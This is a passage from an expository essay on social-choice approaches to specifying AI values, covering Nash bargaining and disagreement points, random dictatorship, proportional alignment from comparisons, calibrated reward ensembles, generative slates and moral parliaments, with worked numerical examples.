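Proposal 2 has the highest sum, but proposal 3 has the highest product. Moore and colleagues set the disagreement point at 1 for every group. They multiply the outcomes rather than the gains over 1, but proposal 3 has the highest product under both calculations.

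Each of the four conditions had 102 participants. One group saw only the numbers. The other three also saw a bar chart whose area represented the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volume represented the product, or both charts. Each group gave 216 responses to 18 scenarios in which the two rules disagreed. With numbers alone, 116 responses (54%) matched the product and 37 (17%) matched the sum. In the conditions with charts, between 145 and 165 matched the product and between 24 and 38 matched the sum. So participants favoured the product even when the only chart they saw was the one designed for the sum.

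The evidence from the numbers-only condition is weaker than it looks. When both rules recommended the same proposal, only 56 of 132 responses (42%) picked it, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. With charts, between 64% and 76% did. The participants were also unusual, since they were all Americans on a crowdwork website and only 646 of the 3,239 people who took the qualifying test passed.

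In the scenario above, a participant could choose proposal 3 just to avoid leaving one group with almost nothing. Moore and colleagues compared the product with two rules that reflect this concern, one that maximises the worst-off group's outcome and one that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the total. Participants preferred the product's choice whenever it differed from either rule's. But at two settings of the inequality penalty, the product and the penalty rule gave the same choice in every scenario tested, so the results don't show whether participants favoured the product or the total with a moderate penalty for inequality.

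The experiment gives little support to Nash's axioms themselves. Participants could see that a dollar for one group was the same as a dollar for another, so they could compare the groups' gains directly. Nash's solution is supposed to make such comparisons unnecessary. All groups also started from the same baseline, so the study doesn't show whether people would still favour the Nash product if the baseline gave one group an advantage.

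Moore and colleagues put the same questions to language models from 2023 and early 2024. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But when the rules agreed in this set of scenarios, GPT-4 beat chance only when the prompt described how to calculate the product but not the sum, even though it could do the arithmetic when asked directly. In a second set of scenarios with more varied numbers, it beat chance in every condition. In *Perceptions of Compromise*, a one-paragraph summary of the research, Moore, Levine and Choi (2024) conclude that capable models also prefer the contractualist approach, meaning the product. The mixed results when the rules agreed suggest that GPT-4 was not applying the product consistently.

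The choice between product and sum may affect few decisions. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to three existing datasets about moral judgments. The rules gave different answers in about 1.5% of 98,694 cases in one dataset, 1% of 291 in another and 0.7% of 12,600 in the third. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which Bakker and others used a language model to write consensus statements. Ranking the statements by the sum, the product or the worst-off person's score gave similar results.

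### Choosing the disagreement point

Calculating Nash's solution is a perfect procedure relative to his axioms. People can adopt the axioms before they know the options, and the axioms don't mention the product of gains that the calculation maximizes. Unlike Arrow's conditions, the axioms are consistent with one another, and they leave exactly one fair outcome. If we know the feasible set, the utilities and the disagreement point, the calculation is sure to find that outcome. People can dispute the axioms, as the objections about monotonicity and urgent needs show, but a group that accepts them gets a stronger guarantee than any voting rule offered.

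But the disagreement point is part of the input. In a house sale, the seller clearly keeps the house if the talks fail. But if stakeholders can't agree on an AI system's values, the developer might release no model, release one with its own default values, or leave the existing systems in use. Suppose having no model is worth (0, 0) to our two groups. The developer's default resembles group 1's specification and is worth (4, 0). The existing systems suit group 2 and are worth (0, 4).

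| Disagreement point | Chance of group 1's specification | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| No model, (0, 0) | 50% | (6, 3) |
| Developer's default, (4, 0) | 67% | (8, 2) |
| Present systems, (0, 4) | 17% | (2, 5) |

Whoever picks the baseline can therefore change the result a great deal without touching anyone's preferences.

Some baselines also give a single person a veto. If the alternative to agreement is no model, a stakeholder who thinks that chatbots shouldn't exist loses from every specification, and the only outcome that leaves nobody below the baseline is to release nothing. If a developer dropped the requirement that nobody end up below the baseline and only maximised the product of the gains, harming two opponents at once could increase that product, because two negative gains multiply to a positive number.

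Parties may also try to change the disagreement point. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to cases where threats can play a role. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0), and group 1 credibly threatens a campaign against the developer that would lower its own utility by 1 unit and group 2's by 4. The disagreement point becomes (−1, −4), and the solution moves from (6, 3) to (9.5, 1.25), so group 1 gains 3.5 units without having to carry out the threat.

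If the theory is meant to predict what negotiators will accept, it should take threats into account. In an earlier RAND report with the same title, Nash (1950) derived his solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation process. But the theory could correctly predict an unfair bargain. Rawls denied that giving to each according to his threat advantage is a conception of justice. As with Rawls's bets, a developer who only calculates the solution can't claim that a fair negotiation produced it.

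The developer could ignore threats and stipulate a fair baseline, but that baseline would need its own justification, which the four axioms don't provide. In our example, every lottery between the two specifications is the Nash solution for some disagreement point. A developer who wanted (10, 1) could get it by stipulating (8, 0). Moore and colleagues argue that specifying a disagreement point is not a significant extra assumption, since it is much like assigning utilities to any other option. That may be true of measuring what a given baseline is worth to people, but someone still has to choose the baseline.

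One natural baseline is the utility each party gets from its worst available option. This treats the parties alike, but adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. In our example, the baseline is (0, 0) and the solution is (6, 3). If someone adds an option worth −6 to group 1 and 0 to group 2, the baseline moves to (−6, 0) and the solution to (3, 4.5). Group 1 loses half its utility because an option it hates was added. The independence axiom is supposed to prevent irrelevant options from affecting the result, but this one affects it through the baseline.

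Another candidate is a lottery that gives each group's favourite specification an equal chance, worth (6, 3). With only the two original specifications, this lottery is already efficient, so the groups have nothing left to bargain over. If the compromise worth (6, 6) is also available, bargaining from (6, 3) leads to (7.5, 4.5), and both groups gain 1.5. But the fairness of this result depends on the judgment that the groups deserved equal chances, which a group with a thousand times as many members as the other would probably dispute.

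## Proportional representation: sharing outputs, chances and influence

When groups disagree, a developer can give each group a share of something in proportion to its size instead of choosing one winner. This is closer to dividing a cake than voting or bargaining is. A value specification can't itself be divided, but a developer can divide the chance to choose it, a chatbot's responses, the places on a list of statements, or the influence over a single compromise.

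Suppose users ask a chatbot for demeaning jokes about a private person they name. Sixty percent of the stakeholders want the chatbot to write the jokes, and 40% want it to refuse. Majority rule gives the 60% everything they want and the 40% nothing.

### Sharing the chance to decide

Under *random dictatorship*, the developer draws one of n stakeholders' names, each with equal probability, and adopts that person's favourite specification. If everyone's utilities again run from 0 for their worst available option to 1 for their best, each person has a 1/n chance of getting 1 and otherwise gets at least 0. Their expected utility is therefore at least 1/n, a proportional share. People who agree with many others do better. In the dispute about jokes, someone who wants a refusal has an expected utility of 0.4, because the 40% who share that view would all choose it.

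A random draw lets stakeholders share a specification that could not otherwise be divided. If two stakeholders want different chatbots, a fair coin toss gives each an expected utility of at least 1/2.

Nobody gains by lying either. Your report matters only if the draw picks you, and then the developer adopts whatever you named, so you do best by naming your real favourite. In 1977 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if people may have any preferences over three or more options, random dictatorship (possibly with unequal chances) is the only strategyproof rule that always picks an option everyone ranks first.

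So random dictatorship is a perfect procedure if fairness means that everyone can expect at least 1/n. People can adopt this criterion beforehand, and the draw is sure to meet it even if others lie. Divide-and-choose protects honest people in the same way, but it can reward a liar.

However, random dictatorship ignores compromises and the strength of people's preferences. Suppose each of two stakeholders values their own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0, and both value a third specification at 0.9. Random dictatorship never picks the third one because nobody ranks it first, so each person expects only 0.5. Or suppose nine people prefer one option by 1 unit of utility each and a tenth person prefers the other by 20 units. If we can compare their units, the tenth person's option has the higher total by 11, but random dictatorship selects it only 10% of the time, while a coin toss would select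 it 50% of the time.

### Fairness before and after the draw

The 1/n guarantee applies only before the draw. Afterwards, one person's values govern the system for everyone, and the others may get 0. With 1,000 stakeholders, someone whose views the other 999 find abhorrent has a 0.1% chance of setting the values of a system that millions of people use.

If we judge fairness before the draw, everyone has the same chance, which is why people use lotteries for things they can't divide, such as one spare ticket that two friends both want. But the friend who loses only misses an event, while the losers of this draw have to live with an AI system whose values they reject. Their complaint is stronger if a compromise was available. In the example with the third specification, the lottery leaves one person with 0 when both could have had 0.9.

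How random dictatorship is classified in Rawls's terms therefore depends on whether the criterion applies to people's prospects before the draw or to the result. If the adopted specification itself must give everyone at least 1/n, random dictatorship can fail even when some specification would meet that requirement.

A developer could reduce the role of luck by drawing a new name for each request. The share of refusals would usually be between 30% and 50% after 100 requests for jokes, and between 39% and 41% after 10,000. Each side would then get close to its share of the responses, instead of a chance of getting all of them.

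### One model that behaves like a lottery

The developer may not need to draw names at all. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a model that chooses between two responses to each query. They assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the response. Let a_z be the difference between the features of the two responses to query z, and p_z the probability that the model picks the first one. The model's *impact* is the average, over the queries it will face, of

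(p_z − 1/2) · a_z.

The vector θ_n lists person n's weights on the features. That person's average welfare, relative to a model that answers by tossing a coin, is the sum of each weight times the model's impact on that feature. Two models with the same impact therefore give each person the same average welfare.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single trained model can match the expected impact of random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as the developer likes. In the dispute about jokes, that model writes the joke 60% of the time. They also show that random dictatorship isn't the only strategyproof method here, since Gibbard's theorem applies only when preferences can vary more widely than their setup allows. A person's welfare is a sum over queries, so lying about one query can't help with another. Deciding every query by majority vote is therefore also strategyproof, although it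 isn't proportional.

They find that if the training queries resemble those the model will face, RLHF has the same expected impact as picking an annotator at random for each query and following that person's choice. If annotators also answer without error, and each is equally likely to label any query, the result is random dictatorship.

Reward training can match random dictatorship or, as found earlier, favour the Borda winner, depending on how strongly the developer trains the chatbot on the scores. A 60/40 split produces a score gap of about 0.41. If the original model gives each response half the time, training with strength k = 1 makes the chatbot write the joke 60% of the time. With k = 5 it does so 88% of the time, and stronger training pushes the figure towards 100%. The equivalence with random dictatorship holds only when the chatbot gives each response with its fitted probability.

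Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the total welfare lost by random dictatorship has no upper limit. The bad cases resemble the one above, in which a large majority with weak preferences outweighs a small minority with strong ones. The researchers didn't find this pattern in four datasets of human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. In each dataset, random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the possible welfare.

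But in the data on chatbot responses from 2,387 annotators, some people did worse under random dictatorship than they would have under a coin toss. The same was true of RLHF and of the model that maximised total welfare. In the dispute about jokes, for example, a proportional share gives the minority the refusal they want only 40% of the time, while a coin toss would produce it half the time.

### Learning shares from comparisons

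Random dictatorship uses each person's first choice, but developers usually collect comparisons between pairs of responses. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, ask how close a model can come to proportional shares using these comparisons. Let w_i be the share of people who rank response i first, and π_i the probability that the model gives response i. A method achieves *population-proportional alignment* at level α if π_i/w_i is at least α for every response that someone ranks first. Random dictatorship achieves this with α = 1.

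No method can guarantee α = 1 from comparisons alone, because different populations can produce the same comparisons. For example, half of one population might rank three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In a second population, half might rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Both populations split evenly on every pair, but A is the favourite of half the first population and of nobody in the second.

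The same trick limits what any method can guarantee. Suppose people split evenly on every pair of M responses. The model must give at least one response a probability of at most 1/M, and that response might be the favourite of half the population. So no method can guarantee an α above 2/M in general, which is two-thirds for three responses and one-tenth for 20.

Kim and colleagues work with an upper bound on each share. Everyone who ranks response i first also prefers it to each rival, so w_i can't exceed i's lowest level of support in any head-to-head comparison. Call this level u_i. Their method sets

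π_i = u_i / (u_1 + … + u_M).

With two responses, u_i equals w_i, so the shares are exact and the chatbot writes the joke 60% of the time. The method is also exact for the five annotators in the section on voting, three of whom ranked the responses A, B, C and two of whom ranked them B, C, A. A's lowest support is 60%, B's is 40% and C's is 0%, so the model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. For the same annotators, the Borda rule always chose B and the maximal lottery always chose A.

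Near-duplicates can distort these shares badly. Suppose a developer adds a second version of the refusal, and people are evenly split between the two versions. Each version has a lowest support of 40%, so the three values are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, which total 1.4. The chatbot now refuses 57% of the time, although nobody has changed their mind about the jokes. Under random dictatorship, it would still refuse 40% of the time.

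A group can also gain by misreporting, but if it makes up a share w of the population, it can't raise the probability of its favourite above (1 + w)/2. For the 40% who want refusals, this limit is 70%, although with only two responses they can't gain anything. Kim and colleagues also prove that no rule can guarantee a positive α while always choosing the Condorcet winner, so a developer has to choose between proportional shares and majority rule, or trade one off against the other.

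Kim and colleagues tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred standard RLHF's recommendations to a random film 78% of the time, but its α was 0, so at least one film that was somebody's favourite was never recommended. The proportional method raised α to 0.49 but lowered the win rate from 78% to 60%. In a test with a language model and ten colours, the proportional method's α was only 0.09, so the worst-served group got less than a tenth of its share. They describe their experiments as initial evidence that the method can scale.

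### Several reward models instead of one

A developer can also preserve disagreement by training several reward models, each with a coherent point of view. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, require a weighted collection of reward models, called an *ensemble*, to match the annotators' split on every pair of responses. If 60% of annotators prefer the joke to a refusal, models with 60% of the total weight should too. An ensemble is *ε-pairwise calibrated* if the average squared difference between the share of annotators and the share of model weight is at most ε.

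If annotators split 60/40, a single reward model that always picks one side has a squared error of 0.16, because it predicts 100% instead of 60%. Two models that pick opposite sides, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, have no error. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed to keep the error within ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many annotators there are. But finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable under standard assumptions, even for one request and when the annotators' exact split is known.

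Their practical method trains models one at a time, each to correct the errors of those before it. They tested it on four datasets with up to eight models each. Ensembles of two to four models had lower errors on new requests than any single model that always takes a side could achieve. Using more than about six models brought little improvement.

Calibration does not guarantee proportional shares. In one population above, half the people ranked the responses A, B, C and the other half ranked them C, B, A. An ensemble of two models, one ranking them B, A, C and the other C, A, B, matches that population perfectly, since both split evenly on every pair. If the developer trains a chatbot on each model and picks one at random for each request, users see B half the time and C half the time, but never A, which half the population likes best. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise comparisons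 can't reveal how often each response in a larger set is people's favourite.

They also prove that calibration falls only slightly if a developer drops models that disagree with the population unusually often. Dropping them may keep dangerous views out of the ensemble, but it also weakens the claim to represent everyone, since models that reflect a small minority's views may be dropped too.

Choosing a model at random is only one way to use an ensemble. The chatbot could also show users several responses, combine the responses into one, or let each user choose the model that suits them.

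### A separate model for each person

Letting users choose leads to full personalisation, in which each person has an AI system trained on their own preferences. Halpern and colleagues explain in their 2026 survey that nobody has enough data to train a separate reward model for every user. Developers instead assume that people's rewards combine a few common components, and estimate each user's mix from a handful of comparisons.

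If people care only about their own assistants, personalisation does better than a proportional share, since everyone could get their favourite. The developer then doesn't need a fairness rule, because nobody's choice makes anyone else worse off.

As the section on cake-cutting explained, this fails when people care about how other people's assistants behave. Someone with a strict assistant can still be named in a joke that a stranger's assistant writes. Halpern and colleagues also report concern that personalised systems could reinforce users' existing views and narrow the information they see, which has led some researchers to call for limits on personalisation. But someone has to set those limits for everybody, which reopens the original dispute.

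### Sharing places on a slate

Another approach is to choose a list of statements, called a *slate*, in which each large group can find its view. The idea comes from committee elections. Suppose n voters each approve of some candidates, and k candidates will win seats. *Justified representation* requires that if at least n/k voters all approve of the same candidate, at least one of those voters approves of a winner. With 100 voters and five seats, this applies to any group of 20 or more who all approve of the same candidate.

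Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, extend this to statements that nobody has written yet. They match each participant to one statement on the slate, so that the groups matched to each statement are equal in size or differ by at most one person. The slate satisfies *balanced justified representation* if, for any utility level t, there is no group of at least n/k people who would all get at least t from the same possible statement but all get less than t from their assigned statements.

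The procedure uses a language model for two tasks. It predicts how well a statement represents a person, based on what that person has written, and it writes new statements for groups of people. If n divides evenly by k, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Among the people who don't yet have a statement, find the statement that n/k of them can rate as highly as possible, judged by the least satisfied of those n/k.
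2. Add it to the slate and assign it to the n/k people who rate it highest.
3. Repeat with everyone else until the slate has k statements.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a group of at least n/k people has a valid complaint, and consider the first round in which any of them received a statement. The whole group was still available at the start of that round, so the procedure could have chosen the statement they all rate at t or higher. The statement it chose was at least as good for n/k people, so everyone who received it rates it at t or higher. At least one of those people belongs to the group, which contradicts the complaint.

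If the language model answers perfectly, the procedure is sure to satisfy balanced justified representation, a criterion that is independent of the procedure. This makes it a perfect procedure relative to that criterion. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, whereas voting rules compare only the options on the ballot.

Real language models make mistakes, however, so a sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), gives a weaker guarantee that allows for errors. It also lets statements have different costs within a fixed budget. If predictions of utility are off by at most β and new statements fall short of the best by at most δ, the guarantee weakens by 2β + δ. With errors of half a point in prediction and one point in writing, a group could be up to two points worse off than it should be and still have no valid complaint. The group may also have to be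 larger before the guarantee protects it. These bounds help only if the developer knows how large the errors are.

Fish and colleagues tested their procedure on abortion policy. They collected written opinions from 100 US residents and produced a slate of five statements, then asked another 100 residents how well the statements represented them. When each statement was matched to 20 people, 84 of the 100 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented, and only one felt less than "well" represented. These figures are high for such a divisive subject, but they come from one small trial and don't show whether a group could have justly complained that another statement would have represented it better.

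A slate of five statements can describe disagreement about abortion without resolving it, but a legislature can't enact five incompatible abortion laws. A chatbot can sometimes answer a contested question by setting out several views. Some people will still object to that format, such as anyone who wants the answer about polygyny to leave out moral commentary.

### Sharing influence over one policy

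If everyone must use the same model, a developer could try to divide influence over it. Parand Alamdari, Soroush Ebadian and Ariel Procaccia propose one way to measure that influence in *Policy Aggregation* (2024). They treat the possible policies as points in a space. A policy's standing with a person depends on the fraction of the space, by volume, made up of policies that person likes no better than it.

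In the dispute about jokes, a policy is the probability p, from 0 to 1, that the chatbot writes the joke. Suppose each group may veto a fraction of the possible policies equal to its share of the stakeholders. The 60% who want the jokes veto every policy below 0.6, and the 40% who want refusals veto every policy above 0.6. Only p = 0.6 remains, the same result as under random dictatorship.

Volume is a weak standard when it applies to each person separately. In the formal framework that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, the possible impacts form a shape that is symmetric around the impact of an AI model that answers every question at random. For each person, the random model is therefore at least as good as half of the possible impacts, measured by volume. That is more than the 1/n that a proportional criterion would require, even though the random model does not depend on what anyone wants.

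Fitting one reward to several groups raises another difficulty, which Dong and colleagues describe as a trade-off between "representation" and the reward's ability to explain people's preferences. Representation here means the features a reward model uses to distinguish responses, not the representation of groups. But those features determine which disagreements between groups the model can detect.

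They split the reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One part comes from features that are too coarse, which lead the model to give the same score to responses that people see as different. The other comes from preferences that no set of scores can fit. Their example is a Condorcet cycle among three responses, like the one in the section on voting. With one feature, the model can't distinguish the first response from the third. With two features, it can distinguish all three, but no scores match the majorities. In both cases the model's best prediction is an even split for every pair, so adding the second feature changes the source of the error but not its size.

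In tests on simulated data and on ratings of jokes and sushi, more detailed features reduced the first kind of error and increased the second. The total error was often lowest at a middle level of detail. Detail isn't harmful in itself, because a model with finer features can always reproduce the scores of a coarser one. With perfect fitting and no limits on the scores, adding detail therefore can't raise the lowest possible total. But the results show that a developer can't make one reward represent conflicting groups just by giving the model more information about the responses.

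### When the rule is yes or no

All these methods need something to divide. If the stakeholders must settle whether the chatbot may ever write demeaning jokes about private people, the 40% who want a ban can't be given 40% of one. With only two policies to choose from, the proportional veto rule becomes majority rule. Each policy is half of the possibilities, so the 60% can veto the ban, but the 40% are too few to veto either policy.

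A developer can still divide chances or responses, but this changes what each side gets. The table shows three ways to do so.

| Method | Result | Chance that a user who asks five times gets the joke |
|---|---|---|
| One draw for everyone | 60% chance of no ban, 40% chance of a complete ban | 60% |
| A new draw for each request | The chatbot refuses 40% of requests | 99% |
| Personal assistants | 60% of users have an assistant that never refuses | 100% for those users, 0% for the rest |

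A new draw for each request gives the minority almost nothing, because all five draws produce a refusal only about 1% of the time. People who want a ban usually want the jokes not to exist, so a refusal is of little use if the next attempt succeeds. For them, a 40% chance of a complete ban is worth much more than a ban on 40% of requests, although both look like a 40% share. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat the two as equivalent because their model assumes that welfare adds up query by query, which is false here.

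Division becomes possible again if the groups have many rules to settle. If the same two groups disagree about ten equally important rules, the 40% could decide four of them. But the groups may not agree on which rules are equally important. For example, few people who object to demeaning jokes would accept control over the chatbot's use of emojis as compensation.

### Whether people want a proportional share

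Under majority rule, the same 40% of people can lose every time. Proportional shares address this problem, and they suit disputes about tone, style or which poems to recommend, where people want something for themselves and can enjoy part of it. If 40% of users like formal prose, it seems fair for 40% of the chatbot's prose to be formal, or better still, for those users to receive the formal prose.

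Proportional representation works poorly for factual questions. If 40% of stakeholders believed a false conspiracy theory, that would not be a reason for a chatbot to endorse it in 40% of its answers.

Claims about harm to others are also hard to satisfy with shares. People who oppose the jokes think the chatbot owes it to the people it would mock to refuse every time. Those who want the jokes may think that nobody is seriously harmed and that the chatbot has no good reason to refuse. A 60/40 division gives neither side what it considers fair. The strength of the victim's claim also doesn't seem to depend on how many stakeholders support it. If support for the jokes rose from 60% to 90%, a proportional method would cut refusals from 40% to 10%, but each joke would hurt its target as much as before.

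A minimum level of protection is closer to what people with such claims want. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise total welfare while keeping every person above a chosen floor. In the data on chatbot responses, this removed the worst outcomes but somewhat lowered average welfare, mostly because a few people's floors were hard to meet. Unlike random dictatorship, the method depends on how strongly people say they feel, so they have a reason to exaggerate.

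Such a floor doesn't distinguish between kinds of harm, such as missing a joke and being the target of one. Suppose the floor is the welfare each person would get from a coin-tossing model, and the jokes are the only issue. People who want the jokes fall below the floor if the chatbot refuses more than half the time, and people who want refusals fall below it if the chatbot refuses less often than that, so the only policy that keeps everyone at the floor is to toss a coin. A developer who wants to protect the target has to decide that the target's loss matters more, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should make such decisions.

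Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues suggest that for highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than an ensemble that mirrors the population. In the dispute about jokes, though, a refusal would give the 40% what they asked for.

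## Moral parliaments: seats for moral theories instead of people

Counting stakeholders doesn't show whether a chatbot owes it to a person to refuse to write a demeaning joke about them. Whoever has to decide may be unsure because several moral theories seem plausible and give different answers. Philosophers call this *moral uncertainty*. A *moral parliament* is one way of acting on it. Each theory gets seats in proportion to the decision-maker's *credence* in it, which is their degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the theory is correct.

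### From a metaphor to a voting rule

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the moral parliament in a short blog post, *Moral uncertainty* (2009). The post begins with someone unsure whether total or average happiness matters. Creating a person who is happy, but less happy than everyone else, might raise the total by 5 units and lower the average by 2. The decision-maker's credences in the two views don't settle what to do, because there is no given way to compare a unit of total happiness with a unit of average happiness.

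Bostrom's suggestion was to imagine delegates of each theory bargaining and voting, and to do what they decide. With 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism, a person might live selfishly but give some income to research on preventing human extinction. He called the model a metaphor that seemed roughly right but left details open. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, date the idea to 2006 and set it out more formally. Their preferred version has four steps:

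1. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its credence, so a theory with a credence of 0.40 gets 40 seats out of 100.
2. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes, propose new options or agree to support a compromise.
3. Each delegate votes for one option, believing that its chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This is *proportional-chances voting*.
4. The option with the most votes wins, although the delegates don't know that this is the rule.

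Suppose three moral theories have credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Each ranks a different specification first, and all three rate a fourth fairly highly.

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Second | 0.35 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 7 |

If all the delegates vote for their favourites, A wins with 40% of the votes. But delegates who expect a lottery think A has only a 40% chance, so the lottery is worth 4 to the first theory, 3.5 to the second and 2.5 to the third. The compromise is worth 7 to each, so they all do better by agreeing to vote for it.

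The deal has to be binding. If the other two delegations keep to it, the first can vote for A anyway and expect 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.2. Every delegation has the same incentive to break the deal, and if they all do, they are back to the original lottery. Newberry and Ord let delegates make deals but don't explain what enforces those deals.

### What the imagined lottery is for

In this example, the delegates might reach the compromise even without the fiction. If they knew that the option with the most votes would win, the second and third delegations could combine their 60% behind the compromise and defeat A.

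The fiction of a lottery matters when one theory has a majority. If the credences are instead 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the first delegation can pass A alone under ordinary voting and has no reason to negotiate. If it believes a lottery will decide, its expected value without a compromise is only 6, so it accepts the compromise worth 7. Bostrom introduced the lottery to avoid giving absolute power to any bloc with more than 50% of the seats.

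Actually holding the lottery would have the same effect on negotiations, but it could select an option that almost every delegate rejects. Newberry and Ord avoid this by counting the votes in the ordinary way at the end. They point out that members of a real parliament would soon notice the deception, but that we can stipulate imaginary delegates who don't.

The deception can still distort the result. Suppose the credences are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. The first delegation now expects 7.5 from the lottery, so it won't give all its votes to a compromise worth 7. But it would gain from a deal that puts 30% of all votes on A and 70% on the compromise, which would raise its expected value to 7.9 and the others' from 1.5 and 1 to 4.9 each. Because the option with the most votes actually wins, the compromise is chosen and the first delegation gets 7. That is less than the 7.5 it expected without a deal,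 and less than the 10 it would have got.

### Comparison with expected moral value

The main alternative is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. Each option gets a score under each theory for how strong the moral reasons for it are. The decision-maker multiplies each score by their credence in that theory, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. The book *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends this approach. In the original three-theory example, it also selects the compromise, which has an expected score of 7, against 4 for A, 3.5 for B and 2.5 for C.

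If we multiply all the first theory's scores by ten, A is worth 100 to it and the compromise 70. The expected score of A becomes 40 and that of the compromise 32.2, so A wins. The parliament's decision stays the same, because the first delegation still prefers the compromise, which gives it 70 for certain, to a lottery worth 40.

Deciding whether A is worth 10 or 100 requires an *intertheoretic comparison*, which is like an interpersonal comparison but between moral theories. Philosophers disagree about whether such comparisons are possible. Newberry and Ord consider it an advantage that the parliament doesn't need them. Avoiding these comparisons also makes the parliament more resistant to *fanaticism*, in which a theory that hardly anyone believes determines a decision because the stakes are enormous according to that theory. Their example is a theory on which killing any insect, even by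 accident, is as bad as killing a human. Under expected choiceworthiness, this theory could dominate a person's life, but in the parliament it would have only a few seats.

Two simpler methods, following the likeliest theory and choosing the option most likely to be permissible, ignore the stakes. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare and favours pork pie, which she would enjoy most. She has 30% in one that also counts vertebrates and favours linguine with clams, 10% in one that counts all animals and favours lentil curry, and 20% in one that forbids only pork. The first method picks the pie and the second picks the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would choose the curry because no delegate strongly objects to it. They are judging how the negotiations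 would probably go, since the example has no scores from which to calculate the result.

### Replacing the delegates with a formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make the bargaining exact with a version of Nash's solution. If theory i has credence p_i, gives option a the score u_i(a) and gets d_i without an agreement, they choose the option or lottery that maximises

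(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (u_n(a) − d_n)^p_n.

The exponents give more likely theories more influence. In the three-theory example, the formula selects the compromise whether the disagreement point is each theory's worst score or its expected score from the lottery over the theories' favourite options.

Other cases are more sensitive to the disagreement point, and the delegates are imaginary, so they have no real fallback to determine it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider using each theory's worst available score, the lottery over the theories' favourite options, or doing nothing as the disagreement point. They find none uniquely compelling.

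The choice of disagreement point can bring fanaticism back. Suppose a theory with 99% credence scores one option 1 and another 0, while a theory with 1% credence reverses those scores. If both theories score disagreement at 0, the formula gives the first option a 99% chance. If the likelier theory scores disagreement at −100 and the other still scores it at 0, the formula selects the second option with certainty. The likelier theory now scores both options so far above disagreement that the difference between them barely affects its part of the product.

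A second difficulty is which choices to decide together. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to preventing human extinction or to local homeless people. She divides her credence equally between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The table shows utilitarianism's score first, then common-sense morality's.

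| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats these as one decision, the formula follows each theory on the issue that matters more under that theory. She lets two people die and gives the money to preventing extinction, which scores 9 on both theories. If she takes the decisions separately, there is nothing to trade, so under the formula she should toss a coin for each, and her expected score is 0 on both theories. Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem when all the theories treat the two issues as separable, because adding scores gives the same answer either way.

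Newberry and Ord recognise the difficulty too. A parliament that considered every decision in a person's life at once would avoid it, but nobody could work out what it would decide. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, reply that a decision should cover whatever plans the agent can decide on at that moment. Jenny can easily settle both questions together, so she should. A developer writing a value specification can likewise settle many questions at once, and by this reasoning should let delegates trade across all of them. Even 20 yes-or-no rules allow more than a million possible specifications.

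Kaczmarek and colleagues also propose a different disagreement point. They model theories as owners in a market, each with a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to its credence. Without a deal, each theory's representative spends its own share. Suppose someone has equal credence in a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. Without a deal, half the money goes to fertility treatment and half to contraception, so the effects cancel out and the result is worth 0 under both theories. Spending all the money on preventing malaria would be worth 3 under both, so the representatives agree to that.

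This baseline makes sense when there is money to divide, but a single value specification can't be divided among the theories. For indivisible choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues instead use a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals its credence. When no deal is possible, a theory with 10% credence that recommends pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others would have a 10% chance of deciding. One co-author finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They alternatively suggest taking the option with the greatest chance of winning the lottery, which resembles Newberry and Ord's final count.

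Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. In the version published in 2024, they call it an open question which approach is better.

### Borda voting and working models

Some moral theories only rank options and provide no scores for bargaining. William MacAskill proposed using the Borda rule for these theories, as Kaczmarek and colleagues note. Under each theory, an option's points equal the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, and these points are weighted by the credence in that theory.

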